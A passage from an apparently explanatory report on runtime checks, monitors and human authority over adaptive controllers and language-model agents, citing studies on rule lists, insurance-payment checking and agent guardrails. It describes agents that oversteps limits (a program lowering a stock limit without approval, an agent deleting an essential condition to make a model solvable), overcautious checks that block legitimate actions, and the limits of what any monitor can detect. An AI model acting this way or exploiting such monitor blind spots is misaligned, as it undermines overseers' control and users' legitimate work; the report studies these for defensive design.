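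A few repairs made the policy reach its goal less often, though most did not. In one block-stacking problem, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92 to 37 percent because the repaired policy got stuck in loops. None of the evaluation states was still unsafe, so the repair would have counted as an improvement if only safety had been checked. Garrone's guardrails are meant to catch such cases, but they can do so only if someone has written a guardrail for reaching the goal.

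### Rule lists for environments the controller has not met

A controller may also have to adapt when it moves to a new environment. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) use language models to write controllers as lists of rules. They then use a probabilistic model checker to test a list on each new environment before the system uses it. Their work shows that rule lists can now be verified, at least in small models.

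The main test is a robot on a grid, which stands in for a robot in a building. The robot must visit three goals in order and avoid an obstacle that moves back and forth. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7.

The rules use general terms such as "closer", for a move that brings the robot nearer to the next goal, and "risky", for a move that may slip into the obstacle's path. They may not contain any number except 0 and 1, so the language model cannot write in the solution to one particular map. Before each run, a program called the adaptation manager builds a model of the new map and goes through these options:

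- *Keep* the current list if the model checker verifies it on this map.
- *Switch* to another stored list if one passes.
- *Generate* a new list with the language model, and store it if it passes.
- *Defer* the run if nothing passes.

In Arya and colleagues' illustration, the current list would reach the second goal before the third with probability 0.793, just under the required 0.8. No stored list meets the requirement either, so the manager has a new one written, which achieves 0.822. A held-out test of 30 runs would have been too small to distinguish the new list from the current one, but the model checker can calculate the difference.

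When a new list fails, the language model receives the states where failure is most likely and the rule responsible for each. One early list avoided the obstacle with a probability of only 0.187, because one of its rules allowed moves that could slip into the obstacle's path. The language model added "not risky" to that rule, which removed such moves on every map. A program then tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or swapping two neighboring rules, much as in Garrone's protocol.

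The researchers tested the finished lists on new maps, most of them larger than any used to write the lists. The table gives the percentage of maps on which the model checker verified each kind of controller.

| Controller | Random maps | Maps that follow a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91 | 89 |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85 | 94 |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 68 |
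| Reinforcement learning | 77 | 60 |
| Decision trees using the same general terms | 58 | 60 |
| Decision trees using raw positions | 1 | 0 |

A figure of 90 percent here means that a list is usable on 90 percent of the maps. The manager would refuse to use the list on the rest, so the figure does not mean that the robot breaks its requirements in one building out of ten. The guarantee comes from the separate check on each map.

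The figure for random maps fell from 91 to 77 percent when the language model started afresh each time, without feedback from the model checker on what had gone wrong. On average, the first list of rules it wrote passed on half or fewer of the maps in its instructions. This is a good reason to rely on the check rather than on the model's skill at writing rules.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. *Synthesis*, in which a tool computes a controller directly from the model and the requirements, took 15 to 103 times as long on the grids. Writing a new list took a median of about 13 minutes. For a single map, synthesis was faster than writing a list at every size timed. A list saved time only when reused, after about nine maps of 10 by 10 cells or three of 14 by 14.

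On the grids, the manager deferred only 5 of 180 runs across five series. Stored lists were enough for 163 runs, and the manager requested new lists for the other 17 and got verified ones for 12. The results were worse for a version of the game Pac-Man in which the controller had to keep the probability of being caught at or below 0.56. No controller passed in games longer than 20 steps. The manager deferred 13 of 36 games, and every attempt to write a new list for them failed. On a model of a Mars rover's resource manager, the rule lists always passed, but so did the simplest decision trees, because the best actions hardly change from one case to the next.

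All of this depends on an exact model of each environment. People also wrote the general terms by hand for each task. Decision trees that used these terms passed on more than half the maps, while those that used raw positions almost never passed.

### When no repair works

A requirement may still be achievable even if every edit on the list fails, because it may need two edits in sequence. Suppose the warehouse program could add new rules only in first place. Each edit in the table would then have failed on its own, but adding the averaging rule and then moving it down one place would have worked. Garrone's resource failures are ambiguous in the same way, because his result covers one edit at a time.

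Trying longer sequences of edits soon takes a lot of computation. With 40 possible edits at each step, there are 1,600 sequences of two and 64,000 of three. The program would also need many more clean runs for each sequence, for the statistical reason given above.

A solver can sometimes prove that one kind of edit cannot work. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of two states that every tree in the policy treats alike. If both states offer the same two actions, and one action is a fault in the first state while the other is a fault in the second, changing the scores cannot correct both. When the solver finds this contradiction, their program adds a tree that distinguishes the two states, making the repair possible. This does not contradict the proof, which covered only changes to the scores.

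A proof that the requirement itself is impossible has to cover every controller. Suppose each unit costs $10 and the warehouse can spend $900 a week, while sales stay at 100 units a week. Adding, deleting or reordering rules can't raise orders above 90 units a week, so stock falls by at least 10 a week. Monday's count drops from 200 to 140 or less in six weeks, which breaks the limit of 150.

For systems that involve chance, synthesis tools can provide this kind of proof by calculating the best result that any controller could achieve. In Pac-Man games of 50 steps, the lowest achievable probability of being caught is about 0.551, so a limit of 0.56 is just achievable but no controller could meet a limit of 0.55. For games of 100 steps, the computer could not build the full model, so Arya and colleagues do not know whether the limit can be met. On the grids, synthesis showed that a suitable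 controller existed for every run that the manager deferred. Those failures came from the search for a rule list, so a person who responded by relaxing the requirement would have done so unnecessarily, because the robot could have met it.

When a requirement is impossible to meet, something other than the controller has to change. Many solvers can help find what to change by extracting a smallest set of conditions that cannot all hold together. In the warehouse, the set would consist of the price, the budget, the level of sales and the stock limit. Changing any one of them by enough resolves the conflict, but the solver has no basis for choosing among them. The manager might borrow money, negotiate a lower price or accept a stock of 120.

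*OptiRepair* (2026) uses language-model agents to repair supply-chain models that contain deliberate errors, such as a factory whose minimum orders exceed its supply. A program then checks that the repaired model makes business sense, for example, that its orders don't swing wildly. Such checks are necessary because an agent can make a contradictory model solvable by deleting an essential condition.

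*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) describes a shield that rewrites its own specification during operation. It detects when the environment breaks the specification's assumptions and weakens a goal only when necessary. The method was developed on a model of a mine pump and an Atari game, where a weaker goal harms nobody. In the warehouse, the smallest possible change might be to lower the stock limit, although the manager would rather borrow. If the program lowers the limit without her approval, that is an authority failure, even if its logic is correct. She could prevent this by deciding in advance which requirements the program may weaken, in what order and by how much.

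### Approving a class of changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices already use a form of advance approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device's software. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

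For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain its X-ray-reading program on images from new types of scanner, provided each new version reaches a stated accuracy on images kept aside for testing. The plan would not cover using the program to diagnose a different disease. The plan's description of changes corresponds to Garrone's list of edits, and its testing method to his held-out evaluation.

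The FDA's reviewers still exercise judgment, but only once for a whole class of changes. They have to decide what could go wrong with versions that do not exist yet, and they generally rely on test results, whereas Gordon had a proof. Her deletion rule is the strongest form of advance approval because the proof covers every deletion an agent could make. Nobody has a comparable proof that a retrained neural network will keep the accuracy of the old version.

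### Adaptation failures that need no reviewer

In an adaptation failure, unlike the other kinds of failure, an earlier version of the controller had the missing property. Software that has kept that version can restore it without searching for a repair. This works as long as conditions have not changed since the earlier version passed its checks. If the controller adapted because sales had doubled, restoring the old rules brings back the problem the update was meant to solve, so the software has to look for a different edit.

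The program can carry out that search without a reviewer if the property the controller no longer satisfies is a written requirement, people have approved the edits the program may make, and a safe controller can run in the meantime. Whether the last condition holds depends on the system. A robot can stand still for the 13 minutes it takes to write a new rule list, and a warehouse can use a simple ordering rule for a week. An aircraft needs a fallback controller that can fly it for as long as the search takes.

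Whether a person needs to approve the repaired controller depends on how it was checked. If a model checker verified it against an accurate model, a reviewer who repeats the check adds little. If the evidence is 30 simulations without a failure, someone has to decide whether a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent is acceptable. That rate might be reasonable for timing stock orders, but clearly not for a car's brakes. The decision can be made before the first repair and applied to all later ones, as in an FDA plan.

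When the search fails, the program has to refer the problem to the manager. A useful report would include the unmet requirement, the edits the program tried, and whether it has a proof that no controller can succeed. Without such a proof, she can allow a longer search or a new kind of rule before she considers giving up the requirement.

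## Checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect

The controllers described so far set a number or picked a move from a short list. A language-model agent in an insurance office has more varied actions, such as opening a file, requesting a document, approving a claim or sending a payment. It acts through *tool calls*, structured requests such as "cancel reservation 4417" that other software carries out. Since the agent chooses its tools as it works, it is at least level 3 on Eslami and Yu's scale. Its "state" is a case file or database, and most of its requirements concern who may do something and on what evidence.

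Checking an AI agent's actions is in some ways easier than checking a car's, because a program can read a database exactly, while a car has to estimate the grip of the road. Blocking a tool call also usually leaves the data unchanged, so waiting is often a safe fallback. But many tools carry out forbidden actions without reporting an error. An airline's booking software may check only that a reservation exists before canceling it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that in 78 percent of a simulated airline agent's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. A monitor that reads only the agent's transcript would miss these failures, so it has to read the database too.

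### One payment, from approval to dispatch

Bhadane and colleagues, in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies the payment. In their design, a separate checking program handles the case like this:

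1. The agent proposes the payment. The checking program reconstructs the case from a log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
2. It checks the amount, the approval, the agent's authority, the required documents, the policy version in force and whether anyone could reverse the payment. Everything is in order, so it allows the payment and stores every value it used.
3. The new estimate enters the log. The amount is one of the stored values, so the program withdraws its permission and repeats the check. The result is now "escalate", which means that the payment waits while a senior reviewer looks at the claim.
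4. If the reviewer approves, the program repeats the whole check, because something else may have changed in the meantime.
5. Immediately before sending the money, the payment software confirms that the permission is still current. No new event may enter the log between this confirmation and the payment.

The program can also request missing evidence, hold an action until someone resolves a condition, refuse it, or allow a reversible action under observation. If several rules apply, it applies the strictest result. If the action has already taken effect, the program can start reversing or compensating for it where possible.

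Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple comparison with the $5,000 limit just before payment would also have caught the change. Their second example needs the stored values. A senior underwriter approves insurance for a commercial property after reviewing three exceptions to the guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The file still contains a valid senior approval, so a check that looks only for an approval would let the agent issue the policy. The program withholds permission because the stored values show that the approval covered three exceptions.

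### Eight ways a workflow can fail

Bhadane and colleagues sort failures in such workflows into eight classes:

| Failure | Example | Usual response | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized commitment | A junior underwriter approves a property that needs a senior | Escalate | Yes, from written authority rules |
| Stale decision | The $4,800 approval after the new estimate | Hold and check again | Yes, if the change reaches the log |
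| Incomplete evidence | The agent issues a policy before the signed statement of values arrives | Ask for the evidence | Yes, for evidence on a written list |
| Ungrounded assessment | The agent reports one issue when the file lists three | Observe or escalate | Only contradictions and missing support |
| Prohibited commitment | The agent issues a type of policy that nobody may issue | Refuse | Yes, from a written prohibition |
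| Unclear rule | A claim falls under neither the old nor the new policy version | Hold | It can detect the gap but not fill it |
| Summary replaces facts | The file keeps "one issue" and loses the three exceptions | Store facts and summaries separately | No, because the evidence is gone |
| Action outside the system | An employee edits the database directly | None at the time | No, because the action never reaches the program |

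Every "yes" in the table depends on the log. If the new estimate is in somebody's inbox but not in the log, the program will follow its rules correctly and still allow the payment. The guarantee also requires that every registered action pass through the checking program and that the rules and past entries stay unchanged.

### Evidence in order, assessment wrong

The checking program can establish that the required evidence is present, has a recorded source, and agrees with the other facts in the file, but not that an assessment is right. Suppose a surveyor mistakes old water damage for storm damage and signs an estimate of $4,500. The estimate is in the file, it comes from a licensed surveyor, and the amount matches the builder's quote. The program would allow the payment every time, because the same record always gives the same result.

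*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that a monitor can answer a question correctly in every case only if any two histories that look the same to it have the same correct answer. Old damage and storm damage can produce identical files but call for opposite decisions, so the insurer needs new information, for example from a second surveyor. The car's camera had the same limit, since it could barely tell a wet road from a dry one.

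Other assessments depend on a criterion nobody has written down. In the property example, the agent summarized the three exceptions as "one material issue", and a program can detect that this contradicts the file. But if the agent had written "three exceptions, none of them material", nothing in the file would contradict it, because whether it is true depends on what the insurer means by "material". A program could apply a definition based on recorded facts, but until the insurer writes one, someone has to judge each case.

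### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote by hand, 27 with failures and 15 without. Scripts supplied the proposals, so no live agent took part. The researchers compared their program with a version that checked each proposal only once.

Later events invalidated 15 approvals. The program identified all 15, held 14 of the actions, and compensated for one that was already under way when the facts changed. The comparison version missed all 15, though both versions caught the eight failures that were present from the start. Rechecking also increased the number of proposals sent to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43. In one case without a failure, the program held an action unnecessarily because the amount had changed, even though it remained within the same limit.

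These counts show that the program works as intended, but they are weak evidence that it is better than the alternatives. The researchers wrote the rules, the cases and the expected results, and they chose a comparison version that could not recheck anything. They say that a system applying the current policy just before each action would detect many of the same changes, but they did not test one. They also have no data from real use. Two of the four authors have e-mail addresses from Runctrl, apparently a company in this business, so they may have a commercial interest in the design.

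The replay also assumed that engineers know which facts each decision depends on. If they leave one out, an outdated approval stays valid, which is a false admission. They could treat every change to the file as relevant, but this causes false blocks. In five extra cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, that approach repeated the check 74 times and needlessly withdrew five permissions. The researchers' own list of relevant facts avoided these repeated checks and withdrawals, but they had also written the cases.

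### Measurements on agents with a written policy

Better evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. Reddy and colleagues wrote four fixed checks for the airline. Each check reads the proposed tool call and the database, then either allows the call or returns a reason for refusing it. With these checks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, completed 42.0 percent of its tasks, up from 29.6 percent without them. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement.

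The researchers then compared every refusal with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a block as false if the solution contained the same action:

| Check | Blocks | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy allows this cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| The baggage change matches the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 0 |

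All four checks are ordinary code that returns the same result for the same input, but the baggage check was almost always wrong. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check. A company that installed all four without auditing them first would refuse many legitimate baggage changes.

Writing each check by hand also takes time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), of the company Corners, had a language model draft the rules from the policy before deployment. Many of the drafts would not have worked. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, but the model's rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that identify customers. A program that compared the drafts with the list of tools found defects in 29 of 79 airline rules and 7 of 53 shop rules, and repaired or rejected those rules.

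That program could not detect a rule that works but contradicts the policy. In a test with a telephone company, the policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The drafted rule instead prohibited the request whenever the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recordings of earlier successful runs, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

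With the corrected rules in place, the share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. The researchers measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules, because a check cannot detect the violations it misses. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two parts of the policy for which the model had produced no rule. By the handwritten rules, all 228 changes blocked for the airline were violations, as were 153 of the 159 blocked for the shop. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before but completed more tasks, so the rules did not reduce violations just by stopping it from working.

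Some requirements concern the order of actions. For instance, an agent must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, translate such rules into logic and use a solver to check each proposed call against everything the agent has done so far. If the call would break a rule, the language model has to generate another. Compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent with GPT-5. The system refuses every call that breaks a written rule, so on those rules it should reach 100 percent. The effect on completed tasks is more informative:

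| Study | Agent's model | Setting | Tasks completed without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26B | Shop | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both | 71.8% | 75.2% |
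| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5 | Both | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different versions of the tasks and Kamath and colleagues count only tasks completed without a violation. Neither difference in the Gemma rows is statistically significant, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed on every attempt when given two, three or four. The GPT-5.2 result comes from a single experiment that nobody has repeated.

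Blocking forbidden actions can help an agent finish its work. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation fails the task, and blocking it gives the agent another chance. This helps only if the tool would have carried out the forbidden action, and the shop's tools already refuse many such actions. When Reddy and colleagues added their own checks there, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected attempts.

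An agent may also fail to recover from a refusal. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times. In Afoud and Wu's design, an agent that has been rejected a set number of times must give up and report which check it failed. In a small pilot on research questions, an agent with these checks answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Without the checks, agents ran until they hit a limit and answered none.

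Checks on an adaptive controller should still work after its language model changes. When Yu and colleagues applied the same airline rules to Llama 3.3, an unrelated model, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 86.9 to 7.1 percent, though the second figure comes from only 28 changes. The program that blocks forbidden calls works the same way with any model, but the number of false blocks can vary because a new model may attempt legitimate actions that the old one never tried. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend a separate audit for each model.

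### Permissions that expire

An approval may be valid only for a while. Ferrando describes an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before it repairs a system, it needs an approval from the last six steps and a saved copy of the system from the last three. In temporal logic, the rule is

repair → (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint),

where O≤k means "this happened at most k steps ago". An approval from five steps ago passes and one from seven steps ago fails. Unlike the requirement that stock eventually recovers, this rule refers only to the past, so a monitor can always decide it from a complete record.

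The wording of a rule affects what happens after a refusal. Suppose the rule is that the agent never requests a repair without approval. One unapproved request breaks the rule permanently, even if the monitor blocks the repair. A system that blocks every action while the rule is broken will then refuse approved repairs too. Ferrando avoids this by checking only whether the current request is permitted, given what has actually happened.

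In a test with 34 scripted requests, six of them unsafe, this monitor let two unsafe requests through. A second monitor, which checked the content and destination of reports, let through two different ones. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the safe requests. A further test used incomplete records. When the record did not state which incident an approval belonged to, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another. When the record covered only one of the two programs involved, the approvals were missing, so the monitor blocked both legitimate reports.

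Existing records of agent runs are often incomplete. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran a temporal-logic monitor on recorded runs from three public collections. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. The paper concludes that such monitoring helps only when the record contains a trustworthy history, and it proposes a twelve-field log format to provide one. With a good record, a monitor can also help locate a fault. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a whole run and uses a solver to identify the call that broke the rule.

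### Corrective actions in a chemical plant

When an agent controls physical equipment, a permitted action can still have dangerous effects. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a simulation to the check. When monitoring software reports a fault, one language-model agent chooses a target state for the plant, and another proposes settings for the valves and pumps. A *digital twin*, a simulation of the plant connected to its data, tests the proposal. Fixed rules then check that the simulated plant recovers fast enough and stays within its limits. If the proposal fails either check, the agents receive the reason and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, the plant's safety system takes over.

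In one simulated fault, a reactor's cooling system gradually loses its ability to remove heat. The cooling valve opens fully, but the temperature keeps rising. The accepted plan reduces the flow of chemicals into the reactor, which then produces less heat and less product.

Across three kinds of reactor fault, the agents found an acceptable plan in 28 of 30 runs with GPT-4.1-mini and 23 of 30 with GPT-4o-mini. The difference came mainly from a cooling valve stuck almost closed, which GPT-4.1-mini handled in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in four. In the other six, telling GPT-4o-mini why its plans had failed did not lead to an acceptable one, and a fixed fallback controller took over. Vyas and colleagues count these runs as failures even though the plant may have stayed safe, so the success rates don't measure plant safety.

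A reactor run took about 50 seconds on average, and a single proposal took two to three seconds. This may be fast enough for a slow chemical process but not for equipment that must respond in milliseconds. The digital twin can test a plan only against faults that engineers have modeled, so its assumptions can fail if a new kind of fault occurs or if the twin differs from the plant.

### Where the written policy is ambiguous

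Even a clearly written policy can have two reasonable readings. Yu and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 160 of the agents' database changes, a sample chosen to include many violations. On the parts of the policy that the handwritten rules covered, the model's verdicts differed from those of the rules in 77 cases. The model got the facts wrong in 30 of these, and the rules missed a violation in three. In another 43, the model's verdict and the rules reflected different interpretations of the policy.

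In 24 of those 43 cases, the disagreement was about customers' consent. The rules required a new "yes" for every change, while the language model accepted one "yes" for several changes announced together. Under the looser reading, the unchecked airline agent broke the policy in 36.8 percent of its changes, compared with 66.3 percent under the stricter one.

No proof or monitor can determine which reading the airline intended. A manager can decide this once, and a program can then apply the decision to every booking. Other questions, such as whether a particular roof has storm damage or whether a senior underwriter should accept a fourth exception, require a person to judge each case. In the replay, rechecking nearly tripled the number of proposals sent to people, so the value of the check depends partly on how reliably they decide.

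## Arguments that some judgments must stay with people

In the previous section, some decisions stayed with people because a file lacked a fact or a policy lacked a definition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that part of the human role would remain even if a company closed every such gap. They call human judgment an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. They define an *anchor* as any point where outside information or a human-authorized standard enters such a system.

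The case for leaving some judgments to people includes a proof about information, a proof about computability and an argument about authority. Both proofs are sound, but the limits they establish apply to people as much as to machines. Only the argument about authority supports giving people a task that better equipment could not take over.

### Two runs with the same record

Suppose a monitor has to certify that a system has kept to its goal. The monitor reads the system's record, which includes every input, internal state, output and log entry available to it. The *principal* is the person or institution entitled to set the goal, and the system has *drifted* if it is pursuing a different one. To certify correctly, the monitor must answer "no drift" for every run without drift and for no others. Li and colleagues show when this is impossible:

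1. Suppose two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the system drifted in only one of them.
2. The monitor receives nothing except the record, so it gives the same answer for both runs.
3. The correct answers differ, so the monitor is wrong about one of the runs.

A second monitor that reads the same record can't help, because it can't tell the two runs apart either. The proof doesn't depend on the system's size, design or training.

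Their example is an entry in a paper's bibliography, with authors, title, journal and year. A checker who reads only the citing paper cannot tell whether the cited paper exists or a language model invented it, because the entry looks the same either way. A person or a program has to search the literature to find out. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist. A checker that approved every paper unread would therefore be right about 99.6 percent of the time and miss every fabrication. The proof rules out certification without error, but it allows statistical monitoring with a known error rate.

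A second example is closer to control. A coding agent has to update service A through an alias. A setting the agent cannot read determines whether the alias points to A or to another service, B, and both return identical responses. The agent's log records a successful update in either case. In this report's terms, an update to B would be an unobserved failure.

The same reasoning leads to Ferrando's condition for monitors in the previous section and to the error bound for the car that can barely distinguish a wet road from a dry one. To apply the proof to their own system, engineers also have to show that such a pair of runs exists in it. The proof does not apply if the record is enough to decide every case, as a reliable stock count is for the limit of 150 units.

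### Where the missing information can come from

The proof does not require a person to supply the missing information. A program can look up the citation in a database of published papers, and an authenticated identity for each service would let the agent tell which one it had reached. Li and colleagues accept this. Extra information from any source is enough if it separates every such pair of runs.

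The proof, like the limit on the car's monitor, applies equally to a human reviewer who has only the same record. Li and colleagues mention a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Comparing the quotation with the judgment exposes this kind of error, and a program with access to court records could make the same comparison.

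Defenders of the human role can answer that someone still has to decide which database to trust. A database may lack an old paper, and the check would then block a genuine citation. Testing the database requires another source, which may also have gaps, so at some point people have to accept a source without further proof. They can do this once, when they design the check, rather than for every citation.

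People are the original source of information about what they want, such as how the airline's ambiguous rule on customers' consent should be read. The argument about information therefore supports a role for people mainly in requirement failures, where they would occasionally need to answer a question. It does not justify having them watch every action.

### Why no program can certify every other program

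A buyer may also want to know whether a controller will keep its goal. Li and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine this for every program over unlimited time. Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

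Now suppose someone claims to have a certifier, a program that reads any controller's code and always determines correctly whether the controller will keep its goal forever. It could then solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Build a controller that pursues its authorized goal and, between actions, simulates P on x one instruction at a time.
3. Make the controller switch permanently to a different goal if the simulated program stops.
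4. Ask the certifier about this controller. "It keeps its goal" means that P runs forever on x, and "it does not" means that P eventually stops.

No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so the certifier cannot exist. Combining several certifiers doesn't help, because a single program could simulate the whole combination.

For example, imagine that the warehouse's controller orders stock normally while it searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers a, b and c for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n a whole number greater than 2. If it ever finds one, it stops ordering permanently. This controller will always keep its goal because the theorem is true, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem. The result rules out a single method that works for all controllers, but people can still prove that a particular controller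 keeps its goal, as they now can for this one.

### What engineers can still prove

The result assumes that the controller may be any program, that the guarantee covers an unlimited future, and that the certifier always returns a correct yes or no. Engineers can drop any of these conditions, and the methods in earlier sections have already done so:

| Condition dropped | What the checker can then do | Earlier example |
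|---|---|---|
| Any program is allowed | Prove a property for all time | The room controller with k between 0 and 0.5 |
| Unlimited future | Check every step up to a fixed time | Neural-network controllers verified for up to 20 seconds |
| Certainty | Calculate or estimate the probability of failure | The platelet policy's 2.9 percent risk of running out |
| An answer in every case | Return "unknown" and refuse approval | The queries that timed out for the video controller |

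The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A deterministic program with finite memory in a fixed environment must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so a checker could in principle examine everything it will ever do. This is usually impractical, because even 100 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰ states. The immediate obstacle to verifying today's neural networks is therefore the amount of computation required. The halting problem would still be an obstacle if engineers wanted one certifier for controllers that may rewrite themselves into any program.

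Handing the question to a person would not get around the theorem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that whatever filled this gap would need an ability no computer has, and that crediting people with it "requires a separate argument". They borrow an analogy from Turing. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Turing studied the effect of adding a statement of that consistency as a new axiom and repeating the step with each stronger system. Adding the axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always recognize a valid way of continuing the sequence. Turing called the ability to recognize one "intuition". The analogy gives no evidence about human reviewers, whose intuition would have to be unfailing for them to do what the certifier cannot.

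The theorem does support checking the controller during operation when nobody can restrict it enough for a complete proof in advance. The next section covers how far apart these checks can be.

### Who may set the goal

A program that lowers the warehouse's stock limit without the manager's approval commits an authority failure, even if its calculation is correct. Li and colleagues describe authority as a standing that an institution's rules confer, separate from any function a machine can perform, so a program can't gain it by calculating better. They cite Suh's preprint *Grounds, Frames, and Standing* (2026) for this view, which divides human interventions in AI agents' work into absorbable and irreducible classes.

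They also distinguish clarifying a goal from revising it. If the manager explains that "stock" includes goods in transit, she supplies information about a goal she already had. If she decides that the warehouse should hold less, she sets a new goal, and the monitor must then measure drift from the new goal.

Someone also has to answer for the result. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible.

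None of this requires approval of each action. The manager can set the goal, the limits and the permitted kinds of change in advance, as the FDA does when it authorizes a change control plan. Li and colleagues divide tasks in this way:

- When a program can check every output against a specification, as in reconciling payments, people review the specification and the verifier. Within that scope, the need for further human input during operation can fall almost to zero.
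- When the task is to choose the goal, as in defining a product or a public policy, AI can analyze and advise, but the principal decides.
- When governing rules require an answerable person to sign, as in some medical and judicial decisions, that person gives the final approval.

Approving every action may not count as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a distinction by Baum and Laux. A person whose approval is required before a process can produce anything is a component of that process. Oversight, on their account, means being able to correct a process that would otherwise run by itself, and a reviewer who routinely approves everything provides none. What people can correct also depends on what they are asked to approve. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong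 detail in a later command, while someone who approves every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

A critic can object that Li and colleagues build much of their conclusion into their definitions. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define the principal as a person or institution, so it is hardly surprising that people or institutions keep the authority. The argument cannot persuade someone who thinks a program could be a principal in its own right. Li and colleagues also leave it to society to judge whether a principal's standard is legitimate. For a company's purchasing software, though, the premises are hard to dispute.

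Another objection is that an institution could adopt a rule allowing a program to revise its own goals. Li and colleagues can reply that the authority is still traceable to the people who adopted the rule. This reply works well if the rule is narrow, such as one that lets the program lower the stock limit to 140 in a holiday week. But if the controller may adopt any goal, at level 5 of Eslami and Yu's scale, the manager who signed the rule would have little control and would still be answerable for purposes she had never considered.

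### What meaningful human control requires

That manager would lack what philosophers call *meaningful human control*. As Li and colleagues summarize the work of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, such control has two conditions. The system must respond to human reasons (tracking), and its behavior must trace back to someone in the chain of design or use who understands the system and its consequences (tracing).

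*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national identity system, and refused someone food. The system failed on tracking because it did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food. It failed on tracing because no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusal. In the warehouse, tracking would require the controller to stop building up stock once goods start to spoil, since the manager never wanted stock for its own sake. Tracing would require that the manager or an engineer understood how the controller orders and could have changed it. Neither condition explicitly requires a person to approve individual orders.

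A person can be present at every moment and still have very little control. Chiodo and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An employee sat at the wheel and could brake or steer, but had no other influence on the car's decisions. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when its software detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left and warned the employee with 0.2 seconds left, roughly a human reaction time. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

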